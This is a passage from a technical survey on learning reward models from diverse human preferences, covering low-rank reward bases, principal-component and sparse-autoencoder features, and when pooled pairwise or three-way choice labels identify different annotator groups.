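Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, apply the rank argument to language models. The name is short for low-rank reward modeling. A table with a column for every possible answer would be impossibly large, so they learn functions that can score any answer:

1. An existing reward model converts each prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. This model stays fixed.
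2. A learned matrix converts the embedding into *B* basis rewards, which all users share.
3. Each user has *B* non-negative weights that sum to one. The user's own reward is the weighted sum of the basis rewards.
4. Training adjusts the matrix and everyone's weights together.
5. For a new user, the basis stays fixed, and only the *B* weights are fitted to a few labels.

Write **R** for the list of basis rewards, **w***ᵢ* for user *i*'s weights and *Dᵢ* for that user's labels, with *y*₊ the chosen answer and *y*₋ the rejected one. Training minimizes

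$$\sum_i \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{(x,y_+,y_-)\in D_i}\log\Big(1+e^{-\mathbf{w}_i^\top(\mathbf{R}(x,y_+)-\mathbf{R}(x,y_-))}\Big).$$

This is the usual Bradley-Terry fit, except that dividing by the number of labels gives every user the same influence.

Bose and colleagues choose *B* by trying values between 2 and 50 and keeping the one that best predicts held-out labels. They do not report which values they selected. The best value for prediction may also differ from the number of objectives. For example, because an annotator's weights must sum to one, they cannot all shrink to fit a noisier annotator. The model can instead fit the noise with an extra basis reward that is nearly the same for every answer, which adds one to *B* without adding an objective.

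They tested LoRe on three datasets. The table compares its accuracy for new users with that of a single reward trained on everyone's labels.

| Dataset | New users | Labels per new user | Single reward | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse users | 1,000 | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit TLDR | 20 | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | 643 | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The PersonalLLM users are simulated. Ten reward models score eight chatbots' answers to each of about 10,000 prompts, and each user is a random weighting of the ten scores. When the users' weights were more uniform, LoRe's lead shrank to three percentage points (96.1% against 93.1%). Since the users share at most ten objectives, this dataset could have shown whether choosing *B* by predictive accuracy recovers the right number of them.

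The Reddit labels come from real workers who compared summaries of posts. The result in the table uses 150 labels from each of the 20 workers in the training set. With 100 labels per worker, the single reward reached 60.0% and LoRe 66.2%, so sharing a basis helped most when data were scarce.

On PRISM, LoRe was as accurate for new users as for those in its training data. PAL, a rival method that scores answers by their distance from a user's ideal point, was almost as accurate for training users (70.8%) but reached only 59.0% for new ones. Four labels are very little evidence about one person's weights, so much of LoRe's gain probably comes from the shared basis. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticizes LoRe and similar methods for representing each person's weights as a single point, with no measure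 of uncertainty. PRISM also lacks the overlap between annotators that the rank argument requires. LoRe connects different people's labels through the embeddings, so any count of objectives would depend on the embeddings too.

### Useful bases and true objectives

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, tested a similar model on simulated users whose objectives they knew. They defined 13 measurable features of an answer, such as its length and its number of adverbs. Each user either liked or disliked each feature and always chose the answer with the higher total score. In principle, 13 learned features would therefore be enough to reproduce every choice. Yet the model performed well on very diverse users only when it learned 32 or more. A developer who took the best-performing number of features as the number of objectives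 would have counted more than twice the true number.

The same experiments show the value of recording who gave each label. The researchers trained an ordinary reward model without annotators' identities and then fitted a separate final layer for each new user. With ten labels per user, this method did no better than giving everyone the same reward. The model trained with annotators' identities predicted about 70% of new users' choices.

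Shenfeld and colleagues tried to name the objectives their method had learned. They simulated 84 users by giving each one two randomly chosen traits from seven attributes, such as whether someone prefers long or short answers. They then asked GPT-4 to describe the answers that scored highest and lowest on each main component of the learned rewards. Several descriptions, including "Informal vs. Formal", resembled attributes they had built in. The random assignment probably helped, because it made users' tastes on different attributes uncorrelated. If real people who like formal answers also tend to like long ones, the main component of their disagreement could be a mixture of formality and length.

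A basis can be useful without matching the true objectives, because any remix of it can produce the same rewards. Shenfeld and colleagues used the basis learned from these simulated users to fit weights for 28 volunteers, with 15 comparisons each. The volunteers preferred the personalized answers to GPT-4o's standard ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%).

Freedman (2026) builds on LoRe in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* but warns that learned bases are not inherently interpretable. Freedman also allows negative weights, so some people can dislike what others value. The paper's experiments avoid remixing by fixing six moral dimensions in advance: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Each answer has a known score on every dimension, so only the weights are left to learn. With 20 comparisons from each simulated annotator, the fitted rewards ordered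 between 86% and 91% of answer pairs correctly. The dimensions' names are as reliable as the scores, which came from the experimenter and not from the annotators' preference labels.

### Principal components of preference data

Other researchers look for objectives in ordinary datasets that don't identify the annotators. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes Decomposed Reward Models. For each of about 550,000 labeled pairs, the method subtracts the embedding of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first along which they vary most, and so on. Each direction serves as a reward that scores an answer by how far the answer's embedding lies along that direction.

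The number of directions equals the length of the embedding, which is 2,048 or 4,096 for the reward models Luo and colleagues used, so it does not indicate the number of objectives. They keep the first 50 directions. PCA does not determine which end of a direction is better, so they also include each direction's opposite, giving 100 rewards. To adapt to a particular preference, they take a few labels that express it and give more weight to the rewards that predict those labels well.

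They tested the method on two benchmarks. RPR has categories such as humor and scientific rigor, and they used five labels from each to set the weights. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, and they used 15. They also tried 100 random directions in place of the principal components, drawn in two ways, and the table shows the better of the two.

| Embeddings from | Benchmark | Single trained reward | Random directions | Principal components |
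|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B reward model | RPR | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Gemma-2B reward model | RewardBench | 73.3% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| Llama3-8B reward model | RPR | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| Llama3-8B reward model | RewardBench | 87.1% | 86.8% | 88.5% |

Principal components did best in every row. With the Gemma model, however, random directions achieved about two thirds or more of the gain, so much of the benefit came from having many directions and a few labels to choose among them, regardless of what the directions meant. Random directions helped less with the Llama model.

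Some single components did very well on one category. With the Gemma model, one component ordered 96.4% of the humor pairs correctly, compared with 69.0% for the trained reward. Choosing the best of 100 rewards inflates such scores, but not by this much. If all 100 ordered 80 pairs at random, the best would get about 64% right. But the same component also tied for best on user-friendliness, so calling it "humor" would be arbitrary.

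### What the labels contribute to the components

The labels have surprisingly little influence on these components. Let **z***ᵢ* be the chosen-minus-rejected difference for pair *i*. Without centering, meaning without first subtracting the average difference, PCA depends only on the second moment

$$\mathbf{S}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{z}_i\mathbf{z}_i^\top.$$

Flipping a label turns **z***ᵢ* into −**z***ᵢ*, and the two minus signs cancel in the product. The components therefore depend on how the answers in each pair differ but not on which answer people prefer, and they stay the same if we flip every label, flip half of them or replace them all with coin tosses.

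With centering, PCA uses **S** − **μμ**ᵀ instead, where **μ** is the average of the differences. Flipping every label still has no effect, because it changes **μ** to −**μ**, which leaves **μμ**ᵀ the same. Flipping only some labels does change the result, but in an unhelpful way. Suppose the two answers in every pair differ by 2 in length and by 1 in politeness, and the longer answer is more polite in half the pairs.

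| Annotators choose | Length, uncentered | Length, centered | Politeness, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| The longer answer | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| The shorter answer | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| At random | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The numbers measure how much variation PCA finds along each quality. Without centering, length is always the main component. When annotators consistently care about length, centering removes it, because subtracting the average removes what the labels have in common. Politeness, which the annotators ignore, then becomes the main component.

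Luo and colleagues center the data. Their derivation assumes centering, and they run PCA with the default settings of the software library scikit-learn, which subtract the average. In real embeddings, the average is probably small compared with the variation between pairs, so the components would be nearly the same with or without centering, and almost independent of the labels.

Their mathematical argument for linking PCA to preferences also has a gap. They approximate the Bradley-Terry fit for small reward differences, with a penalty λ on large weights, and arrive at

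$$\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\mathbf{w}=\frac{2\lambda}{c}\,\mathbf{w},$$

where **Σ** is the covariance matrix of the differences, **w** is the preferred direction and *c* is a constant. This is the equation for a principal component, and they conclude that the preferred direction is one. But *c* comes from approximating 1 − σ(*z*) by ½ − *z*/4, so it equals −¼. The equation then requires **Σ** to reverse the direction **w**, which a covariance matrix never does, and the only solution is **w** = 0. If the average difference is not removed, the same approximation gives

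$$\mathbf{w}=\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac14\mathbf{S}+2\lambda\mathbf{I}\Big)^{-1}\boldsymbol{\mu},$$

where **I** is the identity matrix. This direction depends on the labels entirely through the average that centering removes.

The method can still work well because preference labels influence it in two other places. The main embeddings come from reward models that developers had already trained on preferences, which may explain why the first component alone matched the trained reward on RewardBench. The few labels used for adaptation determine which components count. Luo and colleagues did not check by hand what the components represent.

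### Extracting named features

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) call a quality measurable if the answers in a pair differ on it, and expressed if it also predicts which answer people choose.

Their method first learns measurable features without using any labels. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, represents the difference between two answers' embeddings using only a few active features. A language model then writes a short description of each feature, such as "uses emojis", based on five pairs with high values of that feature. Another language model uses the description to judge 300 further pairs, and the researchers discard features whose values do not match these judgments. They then use the labels to test whether each remaining feature predicts people's choices after accounting for the answers' lengths.

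The analysis uses 32 features for each dataset, of which about four are active in a typical pair. The number 32 is a design choice. Using more features made them more redundant and harder to interpret, and barely improved predictions. Across five datasets, 47 features were statistically significant predictors of the labels. Three outside researchers rated all 47 as interpretable and 41 as helpful.

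Movva and colleagues measured prediction by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a negative one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. The features averaged 0.672 and a fine-tuned reward model 0.766, so a few readable features achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. In one dataset where annotators had also written down their reasons, at least one active feature matched the stated reason 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly selected inactive features.

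Other methods give very different counts. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of this work, found that 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the signal in each of six datasets. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) asks language models to propose written principles that explain the labels. Movva and colleagues found over one and a half times as many significant preferences as that method did. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a reward model with too many features for people to interpret them all by hand, and its examples include features numbered 58353 and 60427. These counts depend on how finely each method divides the text. For example, "uses headings" and "uses bullet points" can be counted as one feature or two, even if people's preferences stay the same.

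Features with fixed definitions avoid remixing because the developer can compute their values before looking at any labels. If the dataset also records who gave each label, estimating each annotator's weights is an ordinary statistical problem. Movva and colleagues did this for Community Alignment, a dataset in which many people gave enough labels to analyze separately. Annotators differed most over whether an answer should use paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Adjusting this one weight for each person, using up to 16 of their conversations, improved predictions by about 1%.

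Even so, a feature can predict labels without being an objective. Movva and colleagues note that their features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them. If polite answers also tend to be accurate, politeness can predict the labels of someone who cares only about accuracy. Rewarding politeness would then make answers more polite but no more accurate.

Community Alignment contains a likely example. Answers that emphasized sustainability won 34 percentage points less often than others, although three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. The researchers read the conversations and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the user's request. The annotators may have been penalizing irrelevance, but a reward model trained on these labels could learn to penalize sustainability itself, including in answers to people who ask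 about it.

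## Pooled anonymous labels and three-way choices

A developer who knows which annotator gave each label can work out each person's win rate on each pair. If the labels are anonymous, the developer can work out only the average over everyone, and very different populations can have the same averages. The developer can identify the groups behind pooled pairwise labels only under some assumptions. Asking annotators to choose among three answers instead of two removes much of the ambiguity.

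### Opposite preferences cancel

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, give a two-line proof that pooled pairwise labels can fail completely. They assume that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, and ask whether the labels identify how the weights vary across the population. Suppose half the annotators have weights **w** and the other half have −**w**. If the first half sees a reward difference of *z* between two answers, the second half sees −*z*. The pooled win rate is then

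$$\tfrac12\sigma(z)+\tfrac12\sigma(-z)=\tfrac12\sigma(z)+\tfrac12\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)=\tfrac12.$$

Every pair splits 50/50, whatever **w** is. The labels therefore can't show what the two halves disagree about, how strongly they disagree, or whether everyone is indifferent.

On A, B and C, the helpfulness and safety annotators from the first example are opposites in this sense, although neither has a negative weight.

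The same cancellation can happen within part of a population, even when the whole population isn't evenly split. Suppose 80% of the labels come from people who agree with one another, and the other 20% come from two equally large groups with opposite preferences. Together, the opposed groups add 10 percentage points to every win rate, whatever they disagree about. Annotators who click at random would add the same 10 points if they supplied that 20% instead. If there is no limit on the number of groups, pooled pairwise labels can't distinguish these cases.

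### Preferences that go together

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove a related result for a modern version of Thurstone's model. In this model, the rewards that a random person assigns to *n* answers follow a joint normal distribution. Each answer *i* has an average reward *μᵢ*. Each pair of answers also has a covariance, which is positive if people who like one tend to like the other. Write *sᵢⱼ* for the standard deviation, across people, of the reward difference between answers *i* and *j*. The win rate is

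$$P(i\succ j)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{s_{ij}}\right),$$

where Φ is the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution. A win rate determines only the ratio of the average gap to its spread. We can therefore change the average gaps slightly, adjust the spreads to match, and leave every win rate as it was.

According to the theorem, with three or more answers, infinitely many combinations of averages and covariances fit the same pairwise win rates. This holds for every population in the model, not just evenly balanced ones. In the simplest case, all the averages are equal, so every pair is 50/50 whatever the covariances are.

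A 1960 example from the economist Gerard Debreu shows why the covariances matter. Commuters choose between a blue bus and two red buses run by different companies. Half prefer blue to red, and half prefer the first company's red bus to the second's. If color matters much more than the company, half the commuters take the blue bus when all three are available, and a quarter take each red one. If tastes for the three buses are unrelated, each bus gets a third. Every pair splits 50/50 in both cases, so a planner with only pairwise data couldn't tell how many blue buses to run.

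### Two groups and five answers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, prove a more encouraging result for a population of exactly two types, each with its own Bradley-Terry rewards, in unknown proportions. If there are at least five answers, the pooled win rates on all pairs identify both types' reward differences and their shares of the population, except in a set of cases of measure zero. Rewards and shares drawn at random from a continuous distribution would have zero probability of being an exception.

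The proof turns the win rates into a system of polynomial equations. Zhang and colleagues first show that if one suitable set of rewards and shares gives a system with no unwanted solutions, then almost every set does. They then find such a set for five answers and check it with computer algebra. Each further answer adds two unknown rewards, which solve linear equations once the first five answers' rewards are known.

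The theorem doesn't contradict the two-line proof, because an even split between opposite preferences is one of the theorem's exceptions. The proof shows some populations can't be recovered, and the theorem shows that such populations are rare if there are only two types. The result on covariances differs because it allows many more kinds of population.

We can see the effect of these assumptions by counting. With *K* types and *n* answers, each type has *n* − 1 unknown reward differences, and there are *K* − 1 unknown shares. The total is

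$$K(n-1)+(K-1)=Kn-1.$$

The data provide one win rate for each of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs.

| Assumed population | Number of unknowns | With 5 answers (10 rates) | With 7 answers (21 rates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Bradley-Terry reward | *n* − 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Two types | 2*n* − 1 | 9 | 13 |
| Three types | 3*n* − 1 | 14 | 20 |
| Normal rewards with any covariances | *n*(*n* − 1)/2 + *n* − 2 | 13 | 26 |

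When there are *K* types and *K* is two or more, the model needs at least 2*K* + 1 answers, so two types need at least five and three need at least seven. The normal model always has *n* − 2 more unknowns than rates, so adding answers doesn't help. If the weights can follow any distribution, no finite number of unknowns describes the population.

Having at least as many rates as unknowns is necessary but not sufficient. With a hundred answers and two types, there are 4,950 rates and only 199 unknowns, but if the types are equally common and have opposite preferences, every rate is 50%. Zhang and colleagues prove nothing about three or more types, so three types need at least seven answers, but seven may not be enough.

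The first example has only four answers, which gives six rates for seven unknowns. Many pairs of annotators therefore fit its pooled labels, including this one:

| Answer | Helpfulness annotator | Safety annotator | First alternative annotator | Second alternative annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2.56 | −0.56 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0.34 | 1.66 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2.50 | 1.60 |

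If the two annotators in each pair give the same number of labels, both pairs produce the same six win rates. But neither original annotator likes any answer better than D, while the first alternative annotator slightly prefers A and the second slightly prefers C.

Public datasets rarely have five answers to the same prompt. Fang and colleagues list two answers per prompt for HH-RLHF and four for UltraFeedback. A developer could combine data from different prompts by assuming that each type's reward depends on the same features for every prompt, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

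With limited data, populations close to an exception are also hard to distinguish from it, because they produce nearly the same labels. If two opposite groups split 51% to 49% and see a difference of 1 between two answers, the pooled win rate is 50.5%. It takes about 47,000 labels on that pair for the gap from 50% to reach twice its standard error. Zhang and colleagues don't bound the number of labels needed, and Fang and colleagues list finding efficient algorithms with proven convergence for such mixtures as an open problem.

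### The trace that disagreement can leave

Pooled labels can reveal disagreement even when they don't reveal who disagrees. In the first example, the divided pair prefers D to B 73% of the time and D to A 69% of the time, although A and B tie. No single Bradley-Terry reward can produce these rates, because a tie means that A and B have equal rewards, so D would beat each of them equally often.

An approximation in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) helps explain where the difference comes from. Let *m* be the average reward difference across people and *V* its variance. The pooled win rate is roughly

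$$\sigma(m)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(m)\,V,$$

where σ″ measures how the logistic curve bends. The curve has no bend at zero, so disagreement has no effect in this approximation when two answers tie on average. Where one answer is ahead, the bend pulls the win rate back towards 50%. For D against A, the two annotators see differences of 0 and 2, so *m* and *V* are both 1. The formula gives 68.6%, close to the true 69.0%. For D against B, both annotators see a difference of 1, so there is no variance and the rate stays at 73.1%.

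The trace doesn't prove that people disagree. A single annotator with equal weights would produce the same rates if comparing D with A were 25% noisier than comparing D with B. This is plausible because A, which is very helpful but dangerous, may be harder to judge. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) therefore treats as more basic the question of whether disagreement reflects lasting differences at all. Repeated labels, covered in the next section, help answer it.

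### The average reward

A developer who must give everyone the same answer may only need to find the one with the highest average reward, without identifying the groups. Shirali and colleagues argue for maximizing average reward partly because other ways of combining people's rewards, such as maximizing the lowest one, depend on constants that the labels don't determine.

Pooled labels don't generally identify this answer either. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Low-income students benefit greatly from hearing about the Pell Grant, a form of financial aid, while high-income students find it slightly annoying to hear about. Suppose 80% of the students are high-income and everyone labels without error.

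| Benefit to low-income users | Cost to high-income users | Labels against mentioning the grant | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 80% | −0.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 80% | 1.2 |

The chatbot should mention the grant in the second case but not in the first, yet the labels are identical. They show how many people prefer each answer, but not how much the choice matters to them.

Noisy labels contain some information about how strongly people prefer one option to another, but not enough to determine which has the higher average reward. Suppose X beats Y in 60% of pooled comparisons. This could happen if everyone puts X ahead by 0.4, or if 70% of people put X ahead by 1.8 and the other 30% put Y ahead by 6. The average reward is higher for X in the first case and for Y in the second.

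Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people choose without error, no method can recover the ranking by average reward for every population. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous model of choice, including Bradley-Terry. These theorems don't contradict the one on two types, because they concern methods that must work for every population. If there really are two types and at least five answers, a method can almost always recover each type's rewards and share, and from these the average reward. That average is meaningful only if both types are equally noisy, since noise sets the unit of each type's rewards.

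### What standard training recovers

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if a developer fits a single Bradley-Terry reward anyway, the reward ranks the answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average win rate against the alternatives. The result assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer its own score.

The reason is that, at the best fit, each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. Writing *r̂* for the fitted reward,

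$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)\big)=\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\succ b).$$

An answer with a higher fitted reward has a larger total on the left, so it must also have won more often.

In the first example, D wins 70.4% of its comparisons, A and C each win 43.7%, and B wins 42.3%. Standard training therefore ranks B last, although A, B and C have the same average reward. B ranks last because it does slightly worse against D than A and C do, which is the trace described above.

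The Borda order matches the order by average reward if people's deviations from the average are independent across answers and all follow the same well-behaved distribution. Otherwise the two orders can differ, even if the majority prefers the answer with the higher average reward in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that annotators can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, a known weakness of Borda voting.

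Shirali and colleagues show that direct preference optimization has the same bias. In one of their examples, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones.

| Summary | Wants long | Wants short | Prefers medium | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

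The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but it ranks first because it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the other summaries. The margin is tiny, but with unlimited data any margin is enough to determine the ranking.

The ranking also depends on which answers the developer includes in the comparisons. In another example, two equally common types give answer 1 rewards of 6 and 3, answer 2 rewards of 1 and 9, and answer 3 rewards of 4 and 4. Answer 2 has the highest average. Answer 1 almost ties with answer 2, but it wins 57% of its comparisons with answer 3, while answer 2 wins 52%. Raising answer 3's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% moves answer 1 above answer 2 in the ranking.

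To see how common this is, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for different political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared as an alternative could change the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions, and the top option for 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability away from an even spread was enough to change the ranking. The problem can therefore arise with real opinions, but because the data were survey responses rather than comparisons of chatbot answers, we can't tell from them how often it affects language models.

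Information about annotators can correct the bias. Shirali and colleagues show that linking pairs of labels from the same person is enough to estimate the variance *V*. If every type labels every pair, the developer can also keep only the pairs on which all types agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that they agree on one answer rather than the other depend only on the sum of their reward differences, from which the developer can calculate the average. The researchers tested this with three simulated types who preferred long, short or medium conversations. The resulting reward model matched the true average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for standard training. The drawback is that the method discards every pair with any disagreement.

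### Pooling helpfulness and harmlessness labels

A single dataset can also combine labels collected under different instructions. In HH-RLHF, annotators judged some pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

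| Training labels and method | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness, standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious use of a normal distribution | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, cautious use of a flexible distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. The cautious versions judge an answer by the bottom 1% of its range, which penalizes answers that do well under one instruction and badly under the other. This nearly halved the jailbreak rate in the better of the two versions.

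The method can learn spreads from pooled pairwise labels without contradicting the result on covariances, because it assumes that the rewards of different answers vary independently. The normal version then has only 2*n* − 2 unknowns, so four answers already provide enough rates. But the assumption fails for the helpfulness and safety annotators in the first example, because those who like A more like C less.

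The researchers also measured the share of the variation in reward that the answer itself explains. For the normal version, this share was 0.89 with helpfulness labels, 0.77 with harmlessness labels and 0.53 with both. The lower share with both was a sign that something was missing from the pooled data. Noisier labels would also lower the share, so a low value alone doesn't show that objectives conflict.

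### Choosing among three

Suppose annotators now see A, B and C together and pick the best. The usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model gives A the probability

$$P(A\mid A,B,C)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}+e^{r(C)}}.$$

The following populations all produce 50/50 labels on every pair of these answers, but they differ when choosing among all three:

| Population | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
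| One annotator with equal weights | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Helpfulness and safety annotators | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| The same two with rewards twice as large | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| The two alternative annotators | 41% | 24% | 35% |

The helpfulness annotator and the safety annotator both rank B second. When B is paired with an annotator's least favorite answer, that annotator picks B unless noise changes the choice. In a choice among three, each annotator's favorite is always present, so B is picked less often. The more strongly the two annotators disagree, the less often either of them picks B.

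The two-line proof also relies on opposite opinions about an answer cancelling, which they don't do in three-way choices. With two equal answers, raising one answer's reward by 1 increases its chance of being chosen by exactly as much as lowering the reward by 1 decreases it. With three equal answers, each starts with a 33% chance, and the same changes move one answer's chance to 58% or 16%, which average 37%.

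Chidambaram and colleagues turn this into a general result by applying a theorem that Fox and colleagues published in economics in 2012. One choice among three from each of infinitely many anonymous people identifies the whole distribution of weights, under these conditions:

- The features of each answer are known, and rewards are weighted sums of them.
- Choices follow the formula above.
- The features vary continuously in every direction around zero.
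- People's weights are independent of which prompts and answers they see.
- Extreme weights are rare enough that the distribution's averages, variances and higher moments determine it.

Because of the first condition, three-way choices show how people weigh features that the developer already has, but not which objectives those features represent, so they don't solve the remixing problem.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove the corresponding result for normal rewards. The frequencies of the six possible rankings of three answers identify the averages and covariances of the rewards, apart from an arbitrary zero and unit. Each pairwise win rate gives the ratio of the average gap between two answers' rewards to the spread of that gap. How often one answer beats both others then gives the correlation between its two leads.

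The calculation is simplest when the three averages are equal. If ρ is the correlation between C's lead over A and its lead over B, then

$$P(C\text{ is best})=\frac14+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}.$$

If C is best a third of the time, ρ is 0.5, as it would be for equally variable, unrelated rewards. If C is best 40% of the time, ρ is 0.81. If it is best half the time, like the blue bus, ρ is 1, so A and B are interchangeable. For more than three answers, the researchers put different triples on the same scale using the pairs they share.

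A developer can estimate how often people would rank three answers in a given order without asking annotators for full rankings, by combining best-of-three choices with ordinary pairwise labels. The probability of ranking A first, B second and C third equals the probability that B beats C in a pair, minus the probability that B is the best of all three. This holds as long as people judge the answers the same way in both settings.

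Zhang and colleagues also cover three-way choices. With two types, these choices almost always identify the rewards and shares if there are at least four answers, while pairs require at least five. Four answers form four triples, each with two independent rates, which gives eight rates for seven unknowns. Three-way choices can therefore usually identify a pool like the one in the first example, which pairs cannot.

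### How many three-way labels

For normal rewards, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues give an algorithm that estimates every average and covariance for *n* answers to within ε. It uses about *n*²/ε² rankings of three answers, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor for rare rankings. They also prove that this dependence on *n* and ε is nearly the best possible. Each pair of answers must appear in about 1/ε² questions, there are about *n*²/2 pairs, and a question about three answers covers only three pairs. Doubling the number of answers therefore takes about four times as many labels, as does halving the error.

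The guarantee is impractical for planning a dataset because of its factor for rare rankings. If the rarest ranking of any three answers has probability γ, the bound contains γ⁻²⁴. Three answers have six possible rankings, so γ is at most one sixth and the factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸. The bound shows how the data requirement grows, but it greatly overstates how much data useful estimates need in practice.

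Even without this factor, *n*² is large for language models, because every answer to every prompt counts as a separate item. A thousand items and an error of 0.1 would give 100 million. Developers would have to reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that similar answers have similar covariances.

### Tests of three-way choices

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested their model by having it predict which of two items a person prefers from that person's ranking of four others. On synthetic data with equal average rewards and strong correlations, the model was right 79% of the time when trained on three-way choices, but only 50% of the time, no better than guessing, when trained on pairs. The model trained on pairs also estimated correlations where none existed, and its estimates could depend on where the fitting algorithm started.

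The benefit was smaller on real data. The researchers converted existing ratings and rankings of films, jokes and sushi into pairs and triples. The table shows three of the sixteen versions they tested.

| Dataset | Simple model without correlations | Correlations from pairs | Correlations from triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, complete rankings | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Netflix, films with over 150,000 ratings | 61% | 56% | 61% |

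Models that learned correlations from triples always did better than models that learned them from pairs, but they rarely did better than models that ignored correlations. Average popularity explained most of what the models could predict in these datasets.

Correlations mattered more when the task was to choose a set of options. For a two-item sushi menu, the simple model picked fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, both popular. The model trained on triples picked sea urchin and ordinary tuna, because sea urchin appeals to people who don't care much for tuna. More people found their favorite on that menu. A developer who offers users a choice of several chatbots faces a similar decision.

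Chidambaram and colleagues tested a method called EM-DPO, which trains one language model for each hidden type. It alternates between estimating the probability that each annotator belongs to each type and retraining the models on labels weighted by these probabilities. They simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made only one choice between phrases such as "act wild and crazy". The table shows how often the best model for each personality predicted that personality's preferences.

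| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known personalities, more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO with three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO with pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

Three-way choices improved accuracy for the two opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but accuracy stayed far below what was possible when the personalities were known. Three-way choices did slightly worse on the third personality. A choice among three contains more information than a choice between two, so part of the gain could come from having more data per user.

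### Longer rankings and the burden on annotators

Longer rankings can separate more groups. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, use a theorem by Zhao and colleagues to show that anonymous rankings of *K* items almost always identify up to

$$\left\lfloor\frac{K-2}{2}\right\rfloor!$$

types, where the brackets mean rounding down. Rankings of six items are enough for two types, and rankings of eight are enough for up to six. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Zhang and colleagues show that rankings of four are enough for two types.

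Myers and colleagues asked people to rank six clips at a time. In one study, 24 participants ranked attempts to fly a simulated spacecraft. Each question told them to favor either soft landings or staying in the air, but the learning algorithm wasn't given the instruction. In the other study, pairs of participants ranked ways for a robot to put a banana on a shelf, according to their own preferences. The algorithm learned two rewards from 15 rankings in each study. Choosing informative questions instead of random ones reduced the number of rankings needed by about 35% for the spacecraft and 10% for the robot. The developer must specify in advance how many rewards to learn.

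People can rank six short clips, but Myers and colleagues warn that longer rankings may take too much time. Choosing among three chatbot answers instead of two means 50% more reading. Neither of the 2026 papers measured how much longer people take to choose among three answers or whether they make more mistakes. A developer who already has pairwise labels can limit the extra work by collecting only best-of-three choices on the same answers.

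## Telling noise from conflicting preferences

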